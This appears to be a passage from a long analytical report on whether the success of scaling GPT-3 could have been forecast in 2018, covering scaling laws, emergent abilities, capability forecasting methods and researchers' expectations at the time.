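Text was a more serious worry. The curve describes the effect of adding more data of the same kind, and nobody had a clean collection of hundreds of billions of words. Raw web text was plentiful. Brown and colleagues used monthly crawls going back to 2016, which came to 45 terabytes compressed, but they found that unfiltered or lightly filtered crawls were of lower quality than curated text. They filtered the crawls down to 570 gigabytes, removed near-duplicate documents, and added books and Wikipedia. An investor in 2018 could have known that the raw text existed, but not how much of it would be left after this processing or whether the slope would be the same for what remained.

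The training itself might also have failed. Baidu's word models began to show higher losses than the trend predicted at 10% of the collection, and its character models at 2%. The team closed much of the gap by adjusting the training settings, mainly by using larger batches of examples and larger steps, and concluded that larger networks and larger data sets are harder to train. The biggest networks also often ran out of memory, and the longest runs took six weeks. Spreading a network over many processors would have helped, but only after substantial changes to the software. A team that attempted 40,000 times the computation would probably have met the same drift many times, and each time it would have had to decide whether the settings were wrong or the trend had ended.

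Model size carried a similar risk. Baidu's largest speech network had 193 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 900 times as many. In the same experiments, adding data without adding parameters eventually stopped helping small networks. One with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million after about 860 hours.

### What OpenAI measured in 2020

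The evidence improved a great deal in January 2020, more than a year after the cut-off date. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and fitted one law for each ingredient of scale:

- Parameters: loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N leaves out the parameters that store the vocabulary and word positions. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by 16%.
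- Data: loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, with D in tokens. Ten times the data cuts it by 20%.
- Computation: loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop/s-days. Ten times the computation cuts it by 11%.

Each law holds only if the other factors are not the bottleneck, and the third also assumes that trainers divide computation optimally between parameters and data. The computation law held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network mattered little. One network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer GPT-2.

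The law for computation was the most important new result, because investors pay for computation. The results also changed the estimate of how much text a large model needs. Baidu's figures implied that a network ten times larger needed about 28 times as much data. OpenAI's implied that about 5.5 times as much was enough to keep the larger network from overfitting, which means memorising its examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Anyone who had planned GPT-3 from Baidu's 2017 paper would have expected to need far more text than OpenAI used.

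Even this was not settled. The two rules for data measure slightly different things, and DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study again revised the balance between parameters and data. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), the Chinchilla study counted all parameters, whereas the OpenAI team had left some out, and its formula includes a term for the irreducible loss in modeling language.

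Kaplan and colleagues also predicted that their laws would break down. The law for computation eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows, and both cannot be true. They calculated that the two lines cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, and they expected the trend to fail at or before that point. The estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, so GPT-3, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, was well within the range where the break might have come. Kaplan and colleagues also said they had no solid theory of why the laws held, which made it difficult to tell when to trust them.

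The break did not come. For GPT-3's family of models the fitted curve is

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

and at 3,640 petaflop/s-days it gives 1.73 nats. The January law gives 1.76 for the same computation, so the forecast was off by less than 2%.

The GPT-2 figure in *The Scaling Hypothesis* is 2.30 when converted from bits to nats, which matches the value the January law for parameters gives for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The perplexity, not the loss, nearly halved between GPT-2 and GPT-3, from about 10 to about 5.7. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a reader as uncertain as the model is. The comparison is approximate in any unit because the two models' figures come from different collections of text.

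### How far the 2018 evidence reached

At the end of 2018, there was very strong evidence that loss would keep falling with another tenfold increase in data. The evidence came from four fields and several kinds of network, and the curve showed no sign of levelling off. An informed person who denied this would have been wrong even on the evidence available then.

A reader of the Baidu paper could have worked out a rough scaling law for computation two years before OpenAI published one. If the best network size grows as the 0.69th power of the data, computation grows as the 1.69th power, and an exponent of −0.066 for data becomes about −0.039 for computation. By this estimate, ten times the computation cuts the loss by 9%, compared with the 11% that Kaplan and colleagues later measured. The 2017 figures came from an older kind of network and slightly underestimated how much scaling would improve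 transformers.

The case for a model of GPT-3's size was much weaker. The natural central forecast was a loss one-third lower than that of Baidu's best word models, but this meant extending a trend measured over a 400-fold range by another 500-fold, to a network design that the measurements had not covered and a body of text that nobody had yet assembled. In 2020 OpenAI had data spanning a hundred-million-fold range of computation and needed to extend the trend only about a hundredfold. In 2018 a careful analyst could have expected the loss to keep falling and still have allowed a substantial chance, perhaps one in three, that a run of that size would end with a loss well above the forecast. The one-in-three figure is a judgement, since no formula gives the odds that training fails or that the text turns out to be poor. The analyst would also have seen that any gain would be small for the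 money, because on Baidu's figures each further 14% cut in loss required about 50 times the computation.

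## Whether lower prediction error foretold useful abilities

An analyst who trusted Baidu's curve in 2018 could have forecast that a model of GPT-3's size would have a loss about a third lower than that of Baidu's best word models. But that forecast alone was no reason to invest, because the analyst also needed to know what a model with such a loss could do, which is hard to infer from average prediction error.

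Specific abilities are hard to predict from loss because loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in 10,000 completes a sum. A model that guesses at random among ten digits has a loss of 2.3 nats on those tokens, and a model that has learned to add might have a loss of 0.1. Learning to add then lowers the average loss by 2.2 / 10,000, or 0.00022 nats. That is about one part in 8,000 of GPT-3's 1.73 nats, too small to see on a graph of loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the problem to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average of a season.

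### The exchange between Branwen and Barnett

In November 2021, Gwern Branwen argued about this in an online discussion with Matthew Barnett, who wrote questions for the forecasting site Metaculus. Barnett thought GPT-3 had been fairly predictable. His argument had three steps:

1. On Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text long used to compare language models, GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend in perplexity.
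2. Scores on particular tasks mostly move smoothly with perplexity.
3. So a competent observer in 2018 who extended the trends would have expected a model with roughly GPT-3's measured performance a year or two after GPT-3 in fact appeared.

Branwen did not dispute the trend, but he thought it was the wrong thing to measure. His argument went as follows:

1. People care about what a model can do, and hardly anyone cares about perplexity for its own sake.
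2. No known rule connects a value of perplexity with an ability. Nothing about a score of 0.80 bits per character (a measure of loss) shows that a model will be useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless.
3. Scores on tasks jump about. The overall curve is smooth only because hundreds or thousands of separate jumps average out.
4. Researchers settled on this measure after seeing that it worked, out of thousands they could have used.
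5. Nobody had written down in advance which abilities would appear at which size.

To support the second step, Branwen invented a conversation with someone who forecasts from the graph. The forecaster can only extend the line. He doesn't know whether learning from examples in the prompt will start at 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters, which ability will follow programming, or how low the loss must go before a company can sell access to the model and pay for further improvements.

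Barnett partly conceded the fifth step. When Branwen asked for a link to anyone who had predicted in 2018 what GPT-2 and GPT-3 would be able to do at their respective sizes, Barnett had none. He answered that this was a far more specific question than whether language models would reach GPT-3's measured performance. That is true, but an investor needs some of those specifics, because a forecast of perplexity can be right even if the resulting model is useless.

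The fourth step is weaker than Branwen made it sound. Another participant pointed out that predicting what a person would write next resembles Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, so there was a reason to care about prediction error before GPT-3. The same participant compared the loss curve with Moore's law, the trend towards more transistors on a chip. Nobody could have predicted the iPhone from a graph of transistor density, but someone who trusted the graph would have been right to expect great things of computers.

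This comparison is the best argument for investing without knowing which abilities will come, but it is weaker for 2018 than for 2021. Chipmakers had decades of sales showing that customers would pay for more transistors, while large language models had no comparable sales record in 2018.

The two sides also disagreed about revenue. One participant observed that the trend in perplexity would help forecast revenue only if one already knew the perplexity at which customers would start to pay. Barnett replied that every product starts earning revenue at some point, and that he expected revenue to grow smoothly afterwards. But someone deciding in 2018 whether to pay for a large model had to estimate when that point would come and how much revenue would follow.

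Much then depends on Barnett's second step. He said he would be surprised to find many sharply nonlinear relationships between perplexity and concrete measures of performance, though arithmetic might be an exception. Unlike most of the exchange, this claim can be checked against experiments.

### The Meena chatbot

Barnett's evidence was Meena, a Google chatbot of January 2020 with 2.6 billion parameters. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, collected 100 conversations with each version of Meena. Crowd workers marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The researchers needed the second mark because a chatbot can make sense by giving dull answers. In a related test, a trivial program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement made sense 70% of the time. A chatbot's score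 was the average of the percentage of its replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

Across versions of Meena, the scores rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell, and differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of their variation. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and scored 72%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that a human-level score might be within reach if they could lower perplexity further.

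This is good evidence that lower loss can steadily improve something people notice. But the versions all came from one family of chatbots, and the task was unusually close to the training objective. A model trained to predict the next reply in a conversation should produce more plausible replies as its predictions improve. The link between better prediction and better performance is less obvious for translation or coding.

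Meena's score also depended on more than its loss. A filter for bad replies and a better method of choosing words raised the score by seven points, to 79%, without any improvement in how well the network predicted text.

Even in this favourable case, the researchers wrote that they were "surprised, but pleased" by the result, because other automatic measures had matched human ratings poorly. If the link surprised specialists at Google in January 2020, an investor at the end of 2018 could hardly have treated it as established.

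### Arithmetic and other sudden gains

GPT-3's arithmetic is the clearest example of the opposite pattern. Brown and colleagues gave each of their eight models 2,000 random problems of each type, with worked examples in the prompt, and counted only exactly correct answers. The table shows the scores of the two largest models. The 8% figure comes from Ganguli and colleagues' report of the same experiment.

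| Operation | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 8% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |

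No model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got even 1% of the three-digit additions right. Between the 13-billion-parameter model and the full one, the fitted loss fell 12%, from about 1.97 to 1.73 nats, while the score on three-digit addition rose tenfold.

Memorisation doesn't explain the result. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked like errors in calculation rather than recall.

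Results on other tasks were closer to what Barnett expected. In one set of tests, the models restored distorted words, and most scores rose smoothly with model size, although no model could read a reversed word. In another, people judged whether a human or a model had written a short news article. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, 55% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% for the full GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell unevenly, with some larger models easier to detect than smaller ones, but it did not change suddenly at the largest model.

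Ganguli and colleagues found two more cases of abrupt improvement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, when guessing gives 25%. The full model, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%. In a Google experiment on programming, a hundredfold increase in model size brought very small gains, but roughly doubling the size again raised the share of generated programs that solved a given problem from 6% to 13%.

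Ganguli and colleagues nevertheless thought that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models. Lower loss tends to go with better performance averaged over many tasks, so a developer can expect broad gains without knowing which ones will be large. This is close to Barnett's position, and it is a sensible way to think about a portfolio of uses. But an investor in 2018 would have had to assume that the relationship held, whereas by 2022 Ganguli and colleagues could check it against several very large models.

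In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that one cannot predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a graph, the score stays near the level of guessing up to some model size and then abruptly rises well above it.

The model size at which an ability appeared also varied from one family of models to another. Three-digit arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. The ability to answer MMLU questions appeared at 175 billion in GPT-3, 280 billion in Gopher and only 70 billion in Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained on more text. The size at which an ability appeared in one family would therefore have been only a rough guide to the size needed in another.

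One of their examples, training a model to follow instructions, is directly relevant to ChatGPT. In a Google experiment, this training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only when the models' training computation reached about 10^23 operations, a third of GPT-3's. An investor who paid for a cheap trial on a small model would have concluded that the method made models worse. Other researchers soon got the method to work in smaller models of a different design, so size was not the only obstacle.

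### How a strict metric creates a jump

In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model can improve steadily for a long time while its score stays near zero.

Take an answer that is ten tokens long and has to be right in full. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p^10:

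- 70% per token gives 0.7^10, or about 3%.
- 90% per token gives 0.9^10, or about 35%.
- 97% per token gives 0.97^10, or about 74%.

The second improvement is smaller than the first when measured token by token, but both look enormous when only perfect answers count, and a model at 70% then appears to have almost no ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a smooth change in a score can produce an abrupt change in the results whenever a test turns that score into a pass or a fail.

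The same reasoning makes GPT-3's arithmetic look less strange. If a three-digit addition requires three correct symbols, the success rate for each symbol is the cube root of the rate for whole answers. By this estimate, the rate per symbol was below 22% for models under 6 billion parameters, 43% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. That is still a large rise, but it no longer looks abrupt over a thirtyfold increase in size. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that Schaeffer and his co-authors found the same pattern with their own measures, as larger models got progressively more digits right.

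OpenAI had already reported something similar in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), published a few months after the GPT-3 paper. The loss on the correct answer to arithmetic problems fell smoothly with model size. The paper also describes researchers asking models of the GPT-3 family for the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave no sensible answer, larger ones mostly answered George Washington both times, and only still larger ones got both right. The loss on the right answer can therefore fall smoothly as models grow, even while their understanding improves in distinct stages.

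### What the better metric leaves unsolved

The metric critique makes abilities look more predictable, but only for a forecaster who already has three things.

Before anyone can extend a curve to forecast an ability, someone has to think of testing a text predictor on the right task, such as addition or following instructions. Wei and colleagues note that people probably still don't know all the tasks these models can do from a prompt.

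The forecaster also needs the right metric, and hindsight can influence which one seems right. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that the focus on smooth metrics "may be hindsight bias", because researchers may identify the smooth metric only after seeing a jump on the natural one. Users usually care about the natural metric. For example, a bookkeeper can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits right. If customers pay for whole answers, demand may rise sharply with the natural metric even when the smooth one improves gradually.

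Lastly, the forecaster needs informative results from small models. A model that gets each token right 30% of the time gives a perfect ten-token answer about once in 170,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 2,000 questions. The forecaster can avoid this by recording the probability the model assigns to the right answer. But a small error in forecasting accuracy per token then becomes a larger error in forecasting the share of perfect answers. A forecaster who expects 95% accuracy per token predicts 60% perfect answers, but if the model reaches 97%, the true figure is 74%.

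Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the critique. On six tasks where small models scored no better than chance, they found that loss was improving all along, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur in classification tests, where the model only has to pick a category, so the score can't be missing partial progress on a long answer.

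Later experiments support them on this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam at many points during training. It measured accuracy and two gradual metrics, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct option. All three stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. This partly supports Barnett's side, because it ties an ability to a level of loss. But, as Branwen complains, a forecaster can learn that level only from models that have already passed it.

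Chance also affects how well a small model performs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares copies of one small model trained from different random starting values. Their scores on an addition test fell into clusters, some much higher than others, and the clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous metric. A company that trained only one small model could have gotten a low score by chance and given up.

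*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. That seems right, and it means Barnett's claim still partly holds. Many task scores improve smoothly as loss falls, or would if researchers measured them differently. The exceptions include abilities that later made the models useful, such as arithmetic and following instructions.

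### Forecasting methods since GPT-3

Since 2020, researchers have tried to predict task scores from forecasts of loss. They had far more data than anyone did in 2018, so their record gives some idea of how hard the problem was.

*Predictions for GPT-N*, a 2020 blog post, was an early attempt to forecast abilities from GPT-3's own results. The post compared scores on 63 tests across the eight model sizes and concluded, mostly by eye, that about half would gain little from further scaling. One of them was Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With a single example in the prompt, GPT-3 had done no better than chance on it, and Brown and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that GPT-3's design was at fault. Wei and colleagues later reported that Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so both the forecast for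 this test and the suspicion about the design were wrong.

OpenAI did better with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's score on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, made from models that had used up to 1,000 times less computation. The formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^−k

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is computation, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. The logarithm undoes the multiplication that makes strict scores jump. In the ten-token example, the negative logarithms of the three success rates are 3.57, 1.05 and 0.30, exactly ten times the loss per token in each case. If the loss follows a power law, so do these numbers.

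This is the strongest evidence that a developer can forecast a useful ability before paying for the full model. But OpenAI is reporting its own success, and the result covers only a subset of the problems. OpenAI also found that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse with scale. The forecast uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve.

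Such forecasts work only over a limited range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested a similar approach by forecasting the performance of a 12-billion-parameter model from models in the same family trained with less computation. The forecasts were useful if those models used at least about a hundredth of the larger model's computation. With only models below that level, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The result comes from one family of models and one benchmark, so the hundredfold limit is a rough guide.

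Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason, which is that they also depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models. On a science exam, their main example, the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer correlated closely with computation, above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer with the wrong ones, the correlation was above 0.75 for only 40% of the questions. The correlation between accuracy and computation was weaker still.

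Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40% on a question with four options. If the other 60% is spread evenly, each wrong option has 20% and the model answers correctly. If a single wrong option has all 60%, the model answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option, and errors in these predictions don't cancel out over many questions.

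The record is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts accuracy directly from the training budget, and finds predictable scaling on several popular benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such regular curves often appear under controlled conditions, but that scaling laws for tasks have been much noisier than those for loss.

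Better methods have reduced the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts the accuracy of other networks from their earlier results. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula. The network learned from the training histories of many publicly available models, so nobody could have built it before those models existed.

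According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have matching abilities if they trained on the same data, even if they differ in size and design. Anyone trying to predict GPT-3's abilities in 2018 could not meet this condition, because measurements on older collections of text could not show which abilities would accompany a given loss on OpenAI's later collection.

Forecasters can also ignore loss and extend trends over time, as Barnett did. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on past results from 38 models. The best method estimated a general ability score from a model's release date, then converted it into a score on a particular test, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Methods that started from the release date did better overall than those that started from computation, which supports Barnett's approach. But converting an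 ability score into a test score requires existing results on that test.

Their work also shows that what a model can do depends heavily on how people use it. With a simple set of tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. Even a perfect method for predicting a model's abilities from its loss would miss such a difference.

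### What an observer in 2018 could have done

The simpler methods required no technology from after 2018. A laboratory could have trained a series of small transformers on the same text, recorded the probability each gave to the right answers on a set of tests, and extended the curves. Some suitable tests already existed, since four of the benchmarks in the 2024 study of multiple-choice exams date from 2017 or 2018. Wei and colleagues point out that researchers had also begun to give language models tasks through prompts, a practice GPT-3 later made popular. A laboratory could also have paid people to rate each model's output, as Google did for Meena.

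The expense would have been modest too. A hundredth of GPT-3's computation is about 36 petaflop/s-days, which would have cost about $46,000 at Lambda's 2020 price. GPT-2 took an amount in the same range, described as "tens" of petaflop/s-days. By the rough hundredfold limit, models up to that size could just about have supported a forecast for GPT-3. An outsider would have had to train new models, because a forecast needs a series trained on the same text, and GPT-1 and BERT had at most about a quarter of GPT-2's parameters.

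Such an experiment would have been informative for some tasks and misleading for others. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 already did well at predicting the last word of a passage, but it scored below 1% on three-digit addition. A laboratory that counted only exact answers would have ruled out arithmetic, and one that had tried instruction training would probably have ruled that out too. Recording the probability the model assigned to the right answers might have kept arithmetic under consideration, if the laboratory had thought to test it.

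At the end of 2018, an observer could reasonably have expected a much larger model to do better on most existing language tests, and could have estimated the improvement on some of them for a modest sum. These methods could not have predicted whether the model would learn new tasks from a prompt, write programs or follow instructions unless the observer already suspected that it might. Because the methods predict only test scores, an investor forecasting revenue would still have had to guess which scores customers would pay for, and how much.

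## What researchers and forecasters expected

If people could have foreseen the returns to scaling, some of them should have written down a forecast. Before GPT-3, researchers published many opinions about where neural networks were heading, but hardly any predicted what score a model of a given size would get on a given task. Those opinions still show how much disagreement a careful reader would have found in 2018. From 2021 onwards, forecasting contests tested whether people who already had access to the scaling laws could predict what larger models would do.

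### Doubts before GPT-3

In January 2018, a month after Baidu's scaling results, the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning*, which set out ten concerns about deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). He warned that the method "may well be approaching a wall".

Several of the concerns apply directly to language models. He argued that deep learning needed too much data, whereas people can learn an abstract idea from a single definition. Someone who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 knows at once whether they have one. He said that networks could not learn from a definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

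Neural networks' skills transferred badly to new conditions. A DeepMind system that played the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Sixteen networks averaged 75% accuracy at answering questions about passages of text, but 36% when researchers added a distracting sentence to each passage.

Marcus also doubted that networks could handle sentence structure, in which one clause can sit inside another. He cited a 2017 experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni on recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. The networks worked when the differences between training and test were small, but failed when they had to combine familiar parts in a systematic new way. Marcus added that a system can't work out who is leaving whom if it can't distinguish "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave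 Mary".

Marcus was right that the networks of 2017 had these failures, but they don't show what a network a thousand times larger would do. He conceded that with infinite data and infinite computation "there might be little need for any other technique", so his disagreement with advocates of scaling was partly about how much data and computation would be enough. He gave no size, score or date, and he qualified most of his concerns with "thus far", so no later result could cleanly refute him. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which comes close to what he said was missing, although it first needed training on 300 billion tokens.

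Marcus opened his paper by quoting François Chollet, a Google researcher, who had written in December 2017 that deep learning had reached "diminishing returns territory" on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. Baidu published its curves for images and speech that same month. The curves are consistent with Chollet's claim, because a power law is a form of diminishing returns. Chollet and Baidu differed only on whether the remaining gains were worth pursuing. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, published later in 2018, compared Marcus's list with the objections that Hubert Dreyfus had raised against an earlier generation of AI. A reader at the time could have taken that comparison as a sign either that the problems were fundamental or that critics always raise such objections.

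### The 2016 survey of researchers

One critic does not speak for a field, so numbers from a larger group are more informative. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 people in May and June 2016, and 352 replied. For each of 32 milestones, they worked out the year by which the respondents' average probability reached 50%. These are the dates for three of the milestones that involve language:

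| Milestone | Year by which the average probability reached 50% |
|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 |
| Writing high-school essays | 2026 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 |

The respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, so the field as a whole did not think useful language abilities were generations away. If ChatGPT or GPT-4 met the standard for school essays in 2022 or 2023, that took six or seven years instead of the predicted ten. The forecast was only mildly off, because giving an event an even chance by 2026 also means giving it a fair chance of coming sooner. The 23-year gap between the essay and book forecasts suggests that respondents thought long, original writing needed more than a better essay writer.

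The individual dates deserve little weight. As few as 24 people answered each milestone question, and the answers depended heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the average probability reached 50% after 45 years. They asked others when machines could take over every occupation, logically a very similar question, and the average reached 50% after 122 years. The 77-year gap suggests that respondents had no firm model of progress.

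The survey also did not cover how respondents thought machines would reach these milestones, which mattered more than the dates to an investor deciding whether to pay for scale. A researcher could expect excellent translation by 2024 and still believe it would require new designs rather than bigger networks.

### People who expected scaling to work

A few people did hold that view, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes or names most of them. Their recorded statements differ a lot in date and content.

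| Person and date | Expectation | How specific | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, 1998 | Affordable computers would match the human brain in the 2020s, after reaching the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s | A price and a decade for hardware, but no task or score | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, 2017 or 2018 | Computation, data and a few other ingredients matter far more than clever methods | Seven ingredients, as he recalls them | No |
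| Richard Sutton, March 2019 | General methods that make use of more computation win in the long run | No size, task or date | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever, summer 2019 | Networks with enough data and computation "will do amazing things" | No size, task or date | By 2020 at the latest |

Moravec, a robotics researcher, argued that AI had stalled for 30 of its first 50 years because computers were too weak. He expected powerful enough supercomputers to exist early on, but thought their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations, so AI would have to wait until a machine costing about $1,000 was fast enough. Branwen points out that the deep-learning boom did begin on cheap hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started it in 2012, ran on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. But training GPT-3 cost around $5 million. Moravec forecast how much computation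 people could afford and when, but not what a network would learn by predicting text.

Amodei's memo is the most interesting of the four and the hardest to check. He described it in 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei*. He had called it "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and it claimed that only about seven things matter:

1. the amount of raw computation;
2. the quantity of data;
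3. the quality and breadth of the data;
4. the length of training;
5. a training objective that can keep driving improvement as the network grows, such as predicting the next word or winning a game;
6. and 7. techniques that keep the arithmetic numerically stable, so that training doesn't break down.

This matches how laboratories later built large language models. But Amodei said the memo was not about language models in particular, since OpenAI was then also working on robots and games. He dates the memo to 2017, but he also recalls that GPT-1 "had just come out", and GPT-1 came out in June 2018. He may have the year wrong, or he may mean that the model already existed inside OpenAI. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, argues that Amodei has not rewritten his past opinions to fit events. That may well be true, but outside investors in 2018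 did not have access to the memo.

Amodei also told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 he "wasn't sure", and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance. He did not define the event exactly, but the context suggests that he meant AI reaching something like expert human ability. After an event happens, people tend to remember giving it a higher probability than they did, so his real figure may have been lower. Even a leading believer inside OpenAI, with better evidence than anyone had in 2018, apparently gave the largest claims about scaling no more than an even chance.

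The evidence that persuaded Amodei also came late. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and its improvement on that text did not carry over well to other kinds. That changed with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web. Amodei remembers giving it a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, a crude version of a statistical method it had not been taught. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he dated his group's recognition of scaling laws to 2019 and 2020.

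Sutton's essay, "The Bitter Lesson", argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge into their programs, only for general methods with more computation to eventually outperform them. Amodei says his hypothesis was basically the same. Yet Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, describes him as unpersuaded by large language models. Patel paraphrases him, with some hesitation, as saying that a system with a truly human ability to learn would not need so much data, or special training environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet. Someone could therefore believe that general methods with more computation would eventually prevail without expecting them to do so through GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

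Sutskever's remark is enthusiastic but contains no claim that could have turned out false. Branwen also quotes him saying that the missing ingredient was conviction, the belief that existing methods would work given enough data and computation. Sutskever mentions labelled data there, so he seems to be describing earlier breakthroughs in fields such as image recognition. Even people at OpenAI were not fully convinced. Greg Brockman, another of the company's founders, recalled that the team "kept waiting to hit a wall" while training a network to play the video game Dota 2.

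Sutton and Sutskever made their statements after GPT-2 came out. Of the four, only Moravec's forecast was public by the end of 2018, and it was about hardware.

### Choosing whom to believe

Branwen writes that the results were unsurprising and easy to predict "if you listened to the right people". He lists Moravec, Sutskever, Amodei, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg. But he made the list in 2020, when he could already see who had been right. An investor in 2018 would have needed a rule for picking them in advance.

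An investor who chose which experts to trust by their track record would have received conflicting advice about scaling. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton created AlexNet. Sutskever went on to champion scale, but Hinton said in September 2017 that the future depended on "some graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything I have said". That year he also wrote with colleagues that convolutional networks, the kind AlexNet used, might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise". His worry was about recognising objects from new angles, so it did not apply to text, but an investor who asked him about making networks bigger would have heard serious doubts. In 2020, after GPT-3, Hinton joked that the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters".

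Legg is also on the list, but following him would have led to a different strategy. He co-founded DeepMind, which according to *The Scaling Hypothesis* held a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis. Branwen says DeepMind thought that each part of an intelligent system would benefit from scale, but that researchers still had to invent the parts one by one, in effect copying a mammal's brain module by module. This is an outsider's reading of the company's strategy, but it fits with DeepMind's decision not to build its own GPT-3.

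OpenAI could have bet on scaling without being very confident that it would work. Branwen notes that the company had less money and fewer people than DeepMind and could never have beaten it with the same approach. If scaling failed, OpenAI would have trailed its rivals, as it expected to do without the bet. A company in that position can sensibly gamble on an even chance of success, even if a comfortable rival with the same beliefs would decline. Microsoft's executives also had doubts, despite their company's money and close access to OpenAI.

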